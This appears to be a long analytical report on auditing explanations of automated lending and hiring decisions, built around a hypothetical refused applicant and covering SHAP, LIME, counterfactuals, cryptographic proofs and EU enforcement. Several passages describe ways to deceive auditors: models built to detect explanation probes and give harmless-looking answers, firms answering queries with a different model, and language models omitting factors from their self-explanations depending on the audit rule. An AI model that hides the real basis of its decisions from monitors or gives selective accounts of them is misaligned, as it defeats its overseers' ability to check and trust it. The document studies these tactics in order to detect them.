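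In a simplified version of Anna's case, half of all applicants have low incomes, 40% have missed a payment, the two are unrelated, and the lender refuses only people with both. It then refuses 20% of all applicants, 40% of those with low incomes, and 50% of those with a missed payment. If the clerk treats a refusal as 1 and an approval as 0 and tries to minimise the squared error, the best starting guess is 20%. Anna's low income adds 20 percentage points to that guess, and her missed payment adds 30.

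Those figures total 70%, although the lender was certain to refuse her. The method adds up separate contributions, so it can't fully represent a rule that depends on a combination. It also ranks the missed payment above the income, although the refusal needed both equally. The missed payment ranks higher only because missed payments are rarer among the other applicants, so the clerk learns more from it.

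Rule of Thumb did well in tests by Rawal and colleagues. In one, they built models that decided entirely by race or gender but gave harmless-looking answers when they detected the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP rely on. In all but one of the ten experiments, LIME and SHAP ranked the real factor as most important in no more than 5% of cases. Rule of Thumb ranked it as most important in more than 89% of cases in every experiment, and in all cases in six of them. A lender could still defeat Rule of Thumb by giving the regulator a false record of its decisions.

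Another test revisited an investigation of Amazon by the news organisation The Markup. The journalists could not access Amazon's ranking system, so they trained a model to imitate it and explained the imitation. Rawal and colleagues trained several imitations that were about equally accurate. Each was right around 70% of the time when predicting which of two products Amazon would put first. SHAP ranked Amazon's own brands as the most important factor in every imitation, but the lower-ranked factors differed between imitations. A company could use these differences to dismiss the findings as a quirk of the journalists' model.

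When applied directly to Amazon's rankings, Rule of Thumb gave the same result for the brands and also showed that it mattered whether Amazon was the seller. That is a useful lead for a competition authority. But this method also fits a simplified model to the rankings, and Amazon could dispute the choice of inputs. If products that Amazon sells also arrive sooner, and the data leaves out delivery times, the apparent effect of the seller may be due to delivery speed. Rawal and colleagues state that the method shows what predicts a decision, not what causes it. They argue that competition law doesn't always require proof of cause. But Anna needs to know the cause, because she wants to know what would have changed the result.

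The method can include facts that the system never received. Rawal and colleagues added race, gender and political orientation to a test of a language model that filtered CVs, and found that they had negligible importance. An auditor could similarly add sex to the lender's records. If half the applicants were women, knowing only an applicant's sex would move the clerk's guess by 4.5 points. That is half the nine-point gap between men's and women's approval rates, which the auditor could have calculated by subtracting one rate from the other.

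Rawal and colleagues present Rule of Thumb as a good fit for the AI Act because, in their view, Article 74(12) lets regulators observe a system's outputs on existing data but not request new outputs. The article mentions only documentation and the data sets used in development. A lender's training data, for example, show whether earlier borrowers repaid but need not include any scores from the finished model. A regulator that wanted to use Rule of Thumb would have to get the outputs from test reports or logs, or demand them under its general powers.

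### Staff and joint enforcement

Regulators also need staff to read this material. The European Parliament and Council gave the delay in setting up national authorities as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. They want the AI Office to have enough permanent staff with deep technical expertise, but left its funding to the EU's ordinary budget procedure. The office can bring in outside experts and auditors, and borrow investigators from national authorities that agree to lend them. It can charge a firm for the cost of enforcement only if it finds a breach, so routine checks depend on its budget.

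Data protection authorities can save some effort by cooperating. The European Data Protection Board, which brings them together, has chosen recruitment as the subject of its 2027 joint enforcement action. In these yearly actions, participating authorities examine the same subject in their own countries, through questionnaires or formal investigations, and then combine their findings. Many employers buy their ranking software from the same few vendors. If an authority sent twenty employers the same questions about the same product, it could compare their answers, and those that described the product differently would be good candidates for an inspection.

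## Whether an explanation can be trusted when its provider has something to lose

A regulator can force a firm to explain its model, but the firm still produces the explanation. Bordt and colleagues argue that post-hoc explanations of complex models can't serve the law's purposes when the firm has something to lose. Their argument requires only that the firm can choose among several defensible explanations, not that it lies.

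### Why a complex model has no single true explanation

Under the law, explanations are supposed to justify people's trust and help them act, for instance by contesting a refusal or doing better next time. Both aims require the explanation to be true.

It is less obvious what a true explanation would be. A model uses only its inputs, so an explanation of a predicted disease might point to the patient's age when the real cause is smoking. There is also no mathematically unique way to divide a complicated calculation among those inputs. LIME measures how the output changes near the case, SHAP compares the case with a reference population, and other methods measure how far an input would have to move to change the decision. These approaches are all reasonable, but they give different results.

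The same thing happens on a small scale with Anna's refusal. The Shapley rule needs a reference applicant to compare her with. Each of the three below scores 620, spends 35% of income on debts and has held the same job for three years:

| Reference applicant | Points for Anna's income | Points for her missed payment | Points for her low debts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earns €40,000, no missed payment | −30 | −30 | +30 |
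| Earns €40,000, one missed payment | −60 | 0 | +30 |
| Earns €30,000, no missed payment | 0 | −60 | +30 |

The arithmetic is right in every row. The lender would probably prefer to send Anna the last one, which doesn't blame her income.

Bordt and colleagues show the effect on Adult-Income, a data set from the 1994 US census. They trained a boosted-tree model to predict from 12 inputs whether a person earned more than $50,000, and it was right 87% of the time. They explained its prediction for one person with four methods: LIME, two versions of SHAP, and DiCE, which derives its scores from counterfactuals. The four sets of scores differed markedly, even though the person, model and data were the same. One version of SHAP attributed a large share of the prediction to the person's age, while capital gains had the highest score under DiCE.

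Bordt and colleagues argue that because the methods measure different things, a firm can choose which of those things to report. They published charts for only a few people, but disagreement between methods is common. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of these methods, cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means that both put the inputs in the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. The survey also cites a proof that no attribution method can have all of a small set of reasonable properties, so some disagreement is unavoidable.

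Counterfactuals give the provider just as much choice. On German Credit, a standard data set with 20 inputs, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. Other researchers have shown that a firm can also deliberately steer explanations.

The argument is weaker against a model as small as Anna's, which can be explained completely. Applicants with both a low income and a missed payment lose 45 points and everyone else gains 15, so having both left Anna 60 points worse off. The ambiguity appears only when a method converts that rule into a separate figure for each input. Even when several accounts are defensible, others can be false. Three years in the job is the best result for that input in the model, so it could not lower Anna's score relative to any reference applicant, and a letter that listed it as a reason for her low score would be false. An examiner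 can catch a lender that sends such a letter much more easily than one that picks the third row of the table.

### Whether checking explanations is redundant

Bordt and colleagues then argue that an examiner gains little from checking a firm's explanations. The examiner must at least be able to query the model to find out whether the explanations have anything to do with its decisions. But an examiner who can query the model can test the decisions directly, for example by comparing how it treats men and women, and then "the explanations are useless". An examiner who also has the source code and training data can confirm that the firm ran its explanation method properly, but not that the method gave the correct account, because no such account exists.

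Honest explanations can save an auditor a lot of work, so calling them redundant goes too far. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) studies an auditor who wants to know whether changing only one input, such as sex, can change a model's decision. If the model is a weighted sum, the auditor needs only one counterfactual, the nearest point that gets a different decision. That point lies straight across the decision boundary, so each input changes in proportion to its weight. If the counterfactual leaves sex unchanged, its weight is zero.

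For decision trees, the explanation was the path of conditions that led to the decision. These are the average numbers of queries the auditor needed to find that a tree used a person's sex:

| Data set and maximum depth of the tree | With explanations | Random tests without explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Adult-Income, 9 | 11 | 248 |
| Adult-Income, 12 | 9 | 299 |
| Adult-Income, 15 | 10 | 160 |
| Credit default, 9 | 17 | 176 |
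| Credit default, 12 | 36 | 276 |
| Credit default, 15 | 54 | 905 |

The saving in test applications depends on the firm telling the truth, and it can disappear if the auditor has to verify the explanations first. Yadav and colleagues show this for anchors, which are short if-then rules under which the model almost always gives the same result. To estimate how often a claimed rule holds to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, their formula requires about 18,400 test applications. If the model is sensitive to sex in 1% of cases, the auditor could instead submit about 300 random pairs of applications that differ only in sex and have a 95% chance of finding at least one such case. For a distrustful auditor who wants to know whether the model is sensitive to sex, Bordt and colleagues are right. But a rule that supposedly has no exceptions takes fewer tests to check, because one counterexample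 refutes it.

A more basic objection is that the regulator may have to examine the explanation itself. The CJEU requires firms to explain the procedure they "actually applied", so a data protection authority enforcing this duty has to find out whether Anna's letter is true. Comparing approval rates for men and women won't show that. A false letter is a breach even if the model treats everyone fairly. The redundancy argument therefore applies to an examiner who would use explanations as evidence about something else, such as discrimination, but not to one who has to enforce the right to an explanation.

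### How many cases it takes to check an explanation

*The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) proves that a customer who receives a single explanation from a service used over a network can't check it. A consumer group could collect many refusal letters and compare them, and *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) works out how many cases the group would need.

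They treat an explanation as a simple rule *g* that should match the model *f* within a region *R* around one person. For Anna, the rule could be "refused", and the region could be everyone with an income under €32,000 and a missed payment in the past two years. The auditor receives a random sample of applications, each with its decision and explanation, and can't submit any of its own. It has to estimate how many of the explanations are bad:

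L = Pr over *x* [ Pr over *x′* ( *gₓ*(*x′*) ≠ *f*(*x′*), given that *x′* is in *Rₓ* ) ≥ γ ]

The inner probability is the share of people in the region for whom the rule gives the wrong answer. If that share is at least γ, a limit the auditor sets, the explanation counts as bad. *L* is the share of all applicants with a bad explanation.

The auditor can test a rule only on other people in the same region, so the size of the regions matters most. Let λ be the share of applicants who fall into the smallest region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the auditor needs a number of cases roughly proportional to 1/λ, so halving that share roughly doubles the number needed. With far fewer cases, any method will give a wrong estimate at least a third of the time for some model and some set of explanations. They also describe a procedure that succeeds with about 1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²) cases, ignoring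 constants and logarithms, where ε₁ and ε₂ are the errors the auditor is willing to accept.

Anna's explanation would be easy to check. The lender refuses everyone with a low income and a missed payment, and nobody else, so all 13,800 applicants refused last year were in that group. A single approval within the group would refute the rule.

Regions can be much smaller when a model has many inputs. A curved boundary looks straight only from close up, and being close to Anna means resembling her in every input. In an artificial example, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg arrange the data on three nested spheres and explain the model with a straight boundary. For a person on the outer sphere, the explanation either is wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−*d*) of the population, where *d* is the number of inputs. With four inputs, that limit is one person in 27, or about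 1,480 of the lender's 40,000 applicants. With ten inputs, it is about two applicants. With 20, it is one person in 1.16 billion, so the auditor could not expect to find anyone to test the explanation on.

Explanations may be easier to audit on real credit data than on nested spheres, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg think anchors can be auditable when a table has few columns. Their framework doesn't cover SHAP, because a SHAP value doesn't come with a region or a rule. The result is most discouraging for consumer groups, which they say can never audit explanations this way when a model has many inputs. A regulator that can query the model can invent 300 applicants who resemble Anna instead of waiting for real ones, although it needs to know enough about real applicants to make them plausible. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that only an auditor with more access to the model can solve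 the problem. They add that even an explanation that passes their test may mislead people in some other way.

### Fixing the method in advance

Regulators could limit firms' freedom to choose their explanation methods. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) proposes requiring manufacturers of medical devices marketed as explaining their results to name the attribution method when they apply for approval, and to validate the device again if they change the method. Otherwise doctors could receive explanations of a kind that the regulator never examined.

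A lender would have to specify more than the name of the method. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists the hidden choices behind such scores, including the reference case and what it means for an input to be absent. If these were settled beforehand, Anna's lender could not pick a convenient reference applicant after seeing her file. If the rule also fixed any random numbers the method used, two examiners would get the same figures.

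It is hard to say which explanation method a regulator should require. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) compares attribution methods on tabular data. It found that none was best in all settings, and warns against settling on one by convention. The regulator should probably choose the method that suits its own concern, as Blattner and colleagues recommend for summaries of credit models. If the industry chose, it could pick the method that made its members look best.

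A rule about explanation methods would also leave the firm free to choose the model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) made 93,510 pairwise comparisons of models on 24 data sets. SHAP and LIME both gave tree-based models systematically different attributions from models based on weighted sums, even when the models' predictions were identical. Bordt and colleagues found something similar for counterfactuals. On German Credit, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for a boosted-tree model also worked for a logistic regression. A lender with two equally accurate models could follow the rule and still launch the one with the more convenient explanations.

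### Letting the auditor produce the explanations

Bordt and colleagues accept that an examiner's tests may look much like an explanation method, but the important difference for them is that the examiner designs and runs the tests. A regulator worried about part-time workers could compare Anna with someone who earned €40,000 and had also missed a payment, and would find that her income lowered her score by 60 points. The lender could complain that this comparison is as selective as its own, so the regulator should state its method and reasons before it sees the results.

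The auditor also has to decide which inputs to test. If it checks only the factors that a letter names, the lender has a reason to leave out those it would rather not disclose. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) studied this problem with language models that had to explain their own answers. Using a small share of the checks on factors regardless of what the explanation named removed the incentive to leave any out, without increasing the total number of checks. The results on five models and four sets of questions fitted this account, although the models responded reliably only when told the rule explicitly. A lender's lawyers would presumably work out the rule without being told. When a letter gives a missed payment as the reason for a decision, the regulator should therefore sometimes test the effect of changing the applicant's income as well.

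The auditor's explanations are only as reliable as the firm's answers to its queries. If the firm answers every query using a model other than the one it deploys, the auditor cannot detect this, as Yadav and colleagues concede in *XAudit*. They suggest that the firm give its model to a trusted third party to answer the queries instead. But someone would still have to verify that the firm handed over the model it uses on customers.

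### Explanation cards

Günther and colleagues would let the firm provide the explanation but require it to state what people may conclude from it. Besides the card for refused borrowers, they designed one for SHAP values, which are easier to misread. They describe a doctor using a model that predicts heart disease. A 43-year-old patient's age has a SHAP value of −0.22, while the value for patients aged 53 is around zero. The doctor might conclude that the model would give this patient a higher risk at 53. In one of their examples, the SHAP values for age rose with age among similar patients, but raising the patient's age lowered the predicted risk. Changing the age can also alter the SHAP values of the other inputs, which a chart of the values for age doesn't show.

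The card plots the SHAP values of the 50 most similar patients and draws two dotted lines around them. To find the lines, the firm varies the age of every patient in the group, keeps everything else fixed and records the largest and smallest changes in the prediction. The doctor can read the chart in the intuitive way if the lines are close together, but can learn little from it about how age affects the prediction if they are far apart. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP values provide some information about a complex model's behaviour if they come with a region in which they stay nearly constant and the permitted variation is small enough.

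The firm calculates all of this itself, so readers can trust a card only as far as they trust the firm. But a card makes dishonesty easier to prove. "Your income contributed −30 points" is hard to refute, because it can be true relative to one reference applicant and false relative to another. "Any income of €32,000 or more would be enough" doesn't depend on a reference applicant, so a regulator could test it by submitting 300 random applications that meet the card's conditions. If the model approved them all, the regulator could be 95% confident that the promise fails in no more than 1% of such cases. The firm can still write a card that is true but covers only a tiny region, though the reader would at least see how small the region is.

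### Cryptographic proofs

A bank that won't reveal its model could still prove that an explanation came from it. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, designed a system for this that combines digital fingerprints with zero-knowledge proofs. It works in four steps:

1. Before it receives any applications, the bank publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights. The settings of the explanation method are either public or part of the fingerprint.
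2. For each application, the bank returns a decision, a LIME explanation and a proof.
3. LIME needs random test points near the applicant. The bank and the applicant each contribute a random number, and the sum determines the points, so the bank can't pick convenient ones.
4. The applicant's software checks the proof without seeing the weights. If it passes, the explanation came from the fingerprinted model and the agreed method.

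The bank needed at most about a minute and a half to produce a proof for a small neural network, and the applicant could check it in about 0.12 seconds. Those times are for networks with two layers of 16 units, on a server with 64 processors. At that rate, one such server would take about two weeks to produce proofs for all 13,800 people Anna's lender refused, which a bank could easily afford. A larger model would take longer. Ordinary LIME gives an empty explanation to applicants far from the approval threshold, because every nearby test point is also refused. A version of LIME for these applicants first searches for the nearest point with a different decision, and its proofs took almost five minutes each.

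Such a proof prevents a lender from explaining one model while using another, or from adjusting the settings for each customer. The people who rely on it still have to trust the model behind the fingerprint, because the system can't rule out that somebody built the model to produce harmless-looking explanations. *ZKBoost* (2026) partly addresses this problem for boosted trees, a type of model common in lending, with a proof that a particular training program produced the model from a particular set of data. The data remain secret, so an auditor would need other evidence that they were suitable. According to *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026), a valid proof of a model's accuracy or fairness covers only the data used in the audit, so the auditor must test on fresh data that are independent of the model.

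A cryptographic proof also can't establish which explanation is right. If the agreed method splits Anna's penalty equally between her income and her missed payment, a valid proof will confirm that misleading split. The proof doesn't verify the facts in her file either. If the bank recorded the missed payment by mistake, the proof would still be valid, and somebody would still have to compare the bank's record with her receipt.

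## Whether explanations reveal wrong or discriminatory decisions

Suppose the lender's letter to Anna is accurate. The combination of her low income and her missed payment lowered her score by 60 points, and she would have got the loan with an income of €32,000 or a clean payment record. She now knows how the model arrived at 590, but not whether the lender was right to refuse her or whether it discriminated against her.

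### When a refusal is wrong

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, judge a decision by the lender's own aims. A lender wants to lend to people who will repay, but it can't know who they are, so it accepts some risk and lends to anyone whose chance of repayment exceeds a threshold, τ. This gives two standards for a correct decision, and neither has to match what the lender does:

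- The normatively correct decision is to approve the applicants who would in fact repay.
- The epistemically correct decision is to approve an applicant if p(x) > τ, where p(x) is the true chance of repayment for people with her features, x.
- The lender's actual decision is to approve her if p̂(x̃) > τ, where p̂ is the model's estimate and x̃ is what the lender has on file about her.

Suppose the lender requires a 90% chance of repayment, and 85 of every 100 people with Anna's income and payment history would repay. The lender is epistemically correct to refuse all 100, although it is normatively wrong about 85 of them. Anna may well be one of the 85, but she can't prove it by repaying because she didn't get the loan. An auditor can at least estimate the 85% repayment rate from the records of earlier borrowers, so the epistemic standard is more practical for an audit.

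### Errors somewhere near the person

An explanation can give people a reason to object if it conflicts with a sensible rule of thumb, such as the common expectation that a larger loan is harder to get. Freiesleben and colleagues found such a conflict in a decision tree they trained on the German Credit data. The tree refused an applicant who had asked for a loan of 1,344, but the nearest counterfactual was a loan of 1,382, meaning that the tree would have approved the larger amount. LIME also gave the amount requested a positive weight.

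They prove that even if the rule of thumb is correct, such a conflict shows only that the model makes an error somewhere near the applicant. They rank what a person might be able to establish, from the strongest ground for reversing a decision to the weakest:

| What the person establishes | Evidence that can establish it |
|---|---|
| The decision is wrong about what she would do | Facts that the model ignored |
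| The decision is wrong given her features | Wrong input data, or equally good models that disagree |
| A decision about someone similar is wrong | A counterfactual or an anchor that conflicts with a correct rule of thumb |
| An estimate for someone similar is inaccurate | A LIME explanation that conflicts with a correct rule of thumb |

Their example for counterfactuals has a single feature, equal to the true probability of repayment. The lender should approve people above a threshold of 0.5 and refuse the rest. But the model doubles the feature for everyone below 0.5, so it gives a person at 0.2 a score of 0.4 and refuses her. Scores pass 0.5 just above 0.25, so her counterfactual is a person at about 0.25, whom the model approves.

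The person at 0.2 could fairly complain that the lender treats two almost identical people differently. However, the refusal was right, and the mistake was approving the person at 0.25, who has only a 25% chance of repaying. If the lender corrected its model, the person at 0.25 would lose a loan and the person who complained would gain nothing.

LIME can reveal even less. As the feature rises from 0.5 to 1, the same model's score falls from 1 to 0. For a person at 0.6, LIME would correctly report that a better feature value lowers the score, which is absurd. The model scores her at 0.8 when it should score her at 0.6, but it rightly approves her and everyone between 0.5 and 0.7. For a person at 0.55, a true anchor might be that the model approves everyone between about 0.25 and 0.75. This exposes wrong approvals below 0.5, but the decision for the person at 0.55 is again correct.

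This is bad news for someone who wants her own refusal reversed, but an auditor is often looking for this kind of error. The tree that rated the larger loan more favorably classified 68% of the test cases correctly. Since 70% of the people in the data were good credit risks, a lender that approved everyone would have been right slightly more often. The odd counterfactual would have been a good reason to test the model, though it didn't prove that the applicant deserved a loan. Freiesleben and colleagues point out that most models make errors somewhere, so an auditor would still have to find out how many people the error affects.

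### Evidence that can justify a reversal

Developers make many arbitrary choices when they train a model, such as the number that starts the random number generator. Different choices can produce models that predict equally well overall but disagree about individuals. Suppose the software firm trains 100 versions of its model by the same procedure, and 60 refuse Anna while 40 approve her. If she should get the loan, 60 versions are wrong about her. If she shouldn't, 40 are. A version picked at random therefore has at least a 40% chance of being wrong. In general, if her data are correct,

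P(wrong) ≥ min(share of versions that approve, share that refuse).

The bound cannot exceed 50%. It is zero if all the versions agree, even if they have all learned the same mistake. The lender could also reply that most versions refuse Anna. Disagreement between versions is probably a better reason to have a person review her file than to approve her automatically.

An auditor could obtain this evidence much more easily than Anna, who has neither the training data nor the code. For a model as small as her lender's, a supervisor's statisticians could train the 100 versions themselves. They could count how many of the 40,000 applicants got a result that depended on an arbitrary choice, and check whether women were overrepresented among them. If the firm supplied the versions, it could pick ones that agreed. Freiesleben and colleagues want the versions drawn at random, without regard to the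 applicant's data.

Anna is better placed than an auditor to show that her input data is wrong, because she has the receipt. Freiesleben and colleagues would let her see what the lender has on file and try corrected values in the model. The lender would struggle to object that the model might be wrong about the corrected data, since it relies on the same model for everyone else. An auditor is better placed to find a fault that has wrongly recorded missed payments in hundreds of files.

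The remaining kind of evidence is a fact the model doesn't use. For example, Anna might have missed a payment because she was in hospital. She is again the most likely to know this. But the lender has no estimate of how much it should matter, so she has to persuade somebody. An auditor can check whether the lender accepts such evidence and how often it changes a decision.

Freiesleben and colleagues support this with a proof that, if the lender's estimates are perfect, more evidence can't increase the expected number of wrong decisions. But the proof treats a wrong refusal and a wrong approval as equally bad, which makes sense only if the lender's threshold for approval is a 50% chance of repayment. Suppose 100 applicants each seem to have a 94% chance of repaying. A lender with a 90% threshold approves them all, and 6 default. If new evidence shows that 50 of them are certain to repay and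 the other 50 have an 88% chance, the lender will refuse the second group. Of these, 44 would have repaid, so the lender now makes 44 mistakes instead of 6. It is still better off, because a 90% threshold implies that a default costs nine times as much as losing a good customer. More evidence about everyone can therefore lead a lender to refuse more applicants who would have repaid, which is a reason to let applicants choose what evidence to add.

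Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave discrimination aside. A lender that refused women loans because fewer of them had repaid in the past might be acting illegally even if its estimates were accurate.

### Enough to start a review

In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) distinguish between evidence that is enough to overturn a decision and evidence that is enough to trigger a review. They adopt the lower standard, for triggering a review, under which a person needs to show only a serious possibility of error. Even the applicant in the German Credit example might get a review on that basis.

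By this standard, some counterfactuals are strong evidence of discrimination. "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" might be enough on its own. Others need supporting evidence. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, was the subject of a discrimination lawsuit over employers' use of personality tests. Knowing that a better test result would have got him an interview would have helped him, but he would still have had to show that his condition explained the result and had little bearing on the job.

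Finding the right counterfactual is difficult. People who want a better result next time need to know about things they can change, such as their work experience, while people who suspect discrimination need to know about traits they mostly can't change, so one explanation will rarely serve both. Traits can also matter in combination. Huang and Grote describe a model that would still reject an applicant if she were white or if she were a man, but would interview her if she were a white man. Ruling out such cases for five traits with two values each would require checking 31 combinations. None of these checks would help Anna, because her lender's model never receives her sex and disadvantages women through the income rule.

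Counterfactuals are also a haphazard way to find wrong data. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because it has the wrong debt-to-income ratio for her. If the bank told her how low the ratio had to be, she would notice the mistake, because she knows hers is lower. But the bank could instead give her an equally true counterfactual about another factor, which wouldn't reveal the mistake. It would be simpler to show her the data and ask whether they were correct.

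A model may also rely on a pattern that is generally sound but doesn't hold for a particular person. Huang and Grote imagine Yaojun, a vegan whom a hospital's model rates at high risk of chronic fatigue. According to the counterfactual explanation, he would be at low risk if he weren't vegan. Vegan diets tend to contain less iron, and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much iron. The explanation gives him grounds to object only if he knows all this.

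Huang and Grote propose letting people ask the model several questions of their own, so that the firm can't choose the only counterfactual they see. People would also get a model card, a short document on how the model performs and which features matter most on average. Case workers with legal and statistical knowledge would help them decide what to ask. For instance, a case worker who knew about Behm's condition might suggest checking the effect of the personality test.

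This would suit Anna, who could test whether the missed payment mattered. But the number of questions would have to be limited, because enough answers could reveal the model or other people's data. Case workers would be expensive, and Huang and Grote leave open how much cost is acceptable. An auditor bound by confidentiality could ask many more questions, but wouldn't know to ask about Yaojun's blood disorder.

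### What a truthful explanation saves an auditor

*XAudit* provides the best theoretical case for giving auditors explanations. Yadav and colleagues proved that one truthful counterfactual explanation shows whether a weighted sum uses a given input. Without explanations, an auditor who reconstructs the model needs a number of queries roughly proportional to the number of inputs.

The scorecard that Anna's lender could have used gives 2 points per €1,000 of income and 10 per year in the job, and deducts 30 per missed payment. (The card stops counting after three years in the job, but a true weighted sum would not.) Anna is 20 points short. If €1,000, one year and one missed payment each count as one unit of distance, the nearest point with a different decision is about €40 more income, 0.2 more years in the job and 0.6 fewer missed payments. Those changes are in the ratio 2 to 10 to 30, the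 same as the weights. If the card also deducted points from women, the counterfactual would change Anna's sex slightly as well.

That is ideal for an auditor but useless to Anna, because nobody can miss 0.4 of a payment. A sensible letter would tell her that €10,000 more income would have been enough, which reveals nothing about the other weights. The result therefore depends on a kind of counterfactual that lenders have little reason to send to customers. The counterfactual also has to be the nearest one, and Freiesleben and colleagues note that most methods only find one that is close. The auditor must also know in advance that the model is a weighted sum.

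Other explanations save fewer queries. Yadav and colleagues show that an anchor can be truthful and still give the auditor no more information than the decision itself. With typical anchors, though, the auditor needed less than half as many queries to estimate the weights to the same accuracy on the Adult-Income data. For decision trees, an audit needs at most about one query for each node, a point where the tree splits or ends. The average in the tests was far lower, even for an Adult-Income tree with 1,158 nodes. On data about forest cover, explanations made little difference, because random testing took only 9 to 17 queries on average and explanations reduced that to 2.

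All these audits test only whether changing one input can change a decision, so Anna's lender would pass an audit that tests sex, despite the gap between its approval rates for men and women.

### Tests on American credit models

Laura Blattner, one of the economists who argued against banning complex models, also led the largest test of explanation tools for lending. For *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023), the non-profit research centre FinRegLab and researchers at Stanford recruited seven technology companies. They used the companies' tools and some open-source ones to explain the same credit models. The researchers had trained these models, which ranged from a logistic regression to a neural network with hundreds of inputs, on American credit records from 2009 to 2017.

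The researchers used nine tools to identify the four inputs that best explained each of 3,000 refusals. They didn't know the right answers, so they tested the tools indirectly in two ways. First, they looked for other applicants with similar values for those four inputs and checked whether the model refused them too. Second, they improved the four inputs and checked whether the predicted risk fell by more than when they improved four random inputs, or four closely correlated ones.

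Four tools did well on both simple and complex models. All four chose the inputs with the largest positive SHAP values, those that had raised the applicant's predicted risk the most. The other five used LIME or ranked inputs by the size of their SHAP values, regardless of direction, and did poorly on the complex models. Anna's case suggests one reason. Her low debts raised her score by as much as her income lowered it, so a tool that ignored direction would list her low debts among the reasons for refusing her.

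The good tools therefore described the model's behavior reasonably faithfully. But a tool could pass both tests even if the model refused the wrong people, because the tests compare the explanation with the model's predictions, not with who repaid. Improving the four inputs also often did not reverse the refusal, especially in complex models, where each input has only a small effect.

In a separate task, the companies had to find changes that would get each applicant approved within a year. For between a quarter and just over a third of the applicants, depending on the model, a company's suggested changes had nothing in common with the reasons it gave for the refusal. Suggestions from two different companies for the same person had no input in common in 62% of cases for the logistic regression and 88% for one of the complex models. Blattner, Stark and colleagues didn't check whether these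 inputs were closely related, so some of the disagreement may be superficial. For example, "reduce your card balance" and "use less of your credit limit" could be much the same advice.

The researchers then compared racial and ethnic minority applicants with other applicants. They had to estimate who belonged to a minority because the credit records didn't include race or ethnicity. They set each model's threshold so that the average predicted default rate among approved applicants was 5%. The logistic regression approved minority applicants at 66% of the rate for others, and the large neural network at 81%. The average difference in predicted risk was about 10 percentage points for both models, so much of the neural network's apparent advantage may depend on the threshold. The researchers found these differences by comparing outcomes, without using an explanation tool.

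The tools helped identify which inputs lay behind the gap. The best ones used both how strongly an input was related to minority status and how much the model relied on it, and they often agreed on at least five of the ten main inputs. The gap shrank considerably when the researchers reweighted the applicants so that both groups had similar values for those inputs. Tools that used only the relationship with minority status, or that removed one input at a time, did poorly.

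However, a lender that knew the inputs still didn't know how to fix the gap. When the researchers followed the companies' advice to drop a few of the worst ones, the gap hardly changed and the predictions became much less accurate. Other inputs can carry nearly the same information. If Anna's lender removed income and retrained its model, for instance, the new trees might rely more on time in the job. Automated searches did better by looking from the start for models with both small gaps and accurate predictions. In a US disparate impact case, once the lender has shown a legitimate business need, the other side has to show that a less harmful alternative would have met it. An auditor looking for such an alternative would learn more from an automated search than from a list of inputs.

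The models were less refined than those lenders use, and the data provider had hidden the descriptions of some inputs, so the companies couldn't apply much knowledge of lending. All the companies took part voluntarily and had good reason to explain the models well. The results show what good tools can do when companies cooperate. They also show that some tools on the market did no better than picking inputs at random.

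### Nine hidden models in France

In June and July 2021, France's supervisor of banks and insurers, the ACPR, tried something closer to a real audit. It asked outsiders to explain credit models without seeing the models or the data used to train them. *ACPR Tech Sprint on the explainability of artificial intelligence* (Dupont, 2022) reports that four banks trained nine models on real data, with between 7 and 322 inputs. Participants could submit applications to the models and see the predicted risk of default, and the banks gave them realistic test data. Professionals and students had separate two-day sessions, each with around a dozen teams, that ended with five-minute presentations to a jury.

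The teams relied heavily on SHAP and on simpler models that imitated the hidden ones. They found some strange behaviour. One model's predicted risk stopped changing for loans longer than ten years, and the team suspected that the bank had few such loans in its training data but couldn't prove it. Other teams got surprising results from implausible applicants, such as a 50-year-old student. Identifying the type of model was extremely difficult. How hard a model was to explain depended more on the number of inputs than on the complexity of its design.

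The organisers had also planted a difference between two of the models. Both were random forests, which combine many decision trees, but one bank had trained the second on data with extra examples of people who defaulted without any earlier trouble at the bank. That model therefore gave less weight to earlier trouble. The explanations showed this, but the lower weight could also have meant that the two models had different structures. Dupont reports that the puzzle was too hard to solve in the time available.

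The exercise provides little evidence on whether the models' decisions were right, because the organisers had told participants not to assess that. Fairness was an optional task that the teams rarely attempted. Two days is also very short for an audit, and with more time a team might have compared the two random forests closely enough to find the planted difference. Since the participants were specialists, their results don't show whether a refused applicant could recognise discrimination from an explanation. The FinRegLab study didn't test this either.

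Even so, the planted difference is a useful warning for an auditor who is offered explanations instead of records. Teams with good methods and truthful answers from the models could see that one model gave less weight to earlier trouble, but not why. If the supervisor had given them the two sets of training data, they could have counted the defaults in each.

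## What completed audits and investigations relied on

The French exercise tested volunteers on models that had not been accused of any failing. In a real investigation, the examiner has to prove a specific failing, and the organisation often has a reason to resist. Six cases from Europe and the United States give some idea of what evidence has been enough. None of the published findings depended on the organisation under examination explaining a model, although several examiners criticised how little the organisation had told people.

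### Uber's automatic suspensions

In August 2026, the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts and telling the drivers too little about it. The fine would be the second-largest yet under the GDPR, according to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, a Reuters report based on the decision. Uber has appealed, and no court has made a final ruling yet, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

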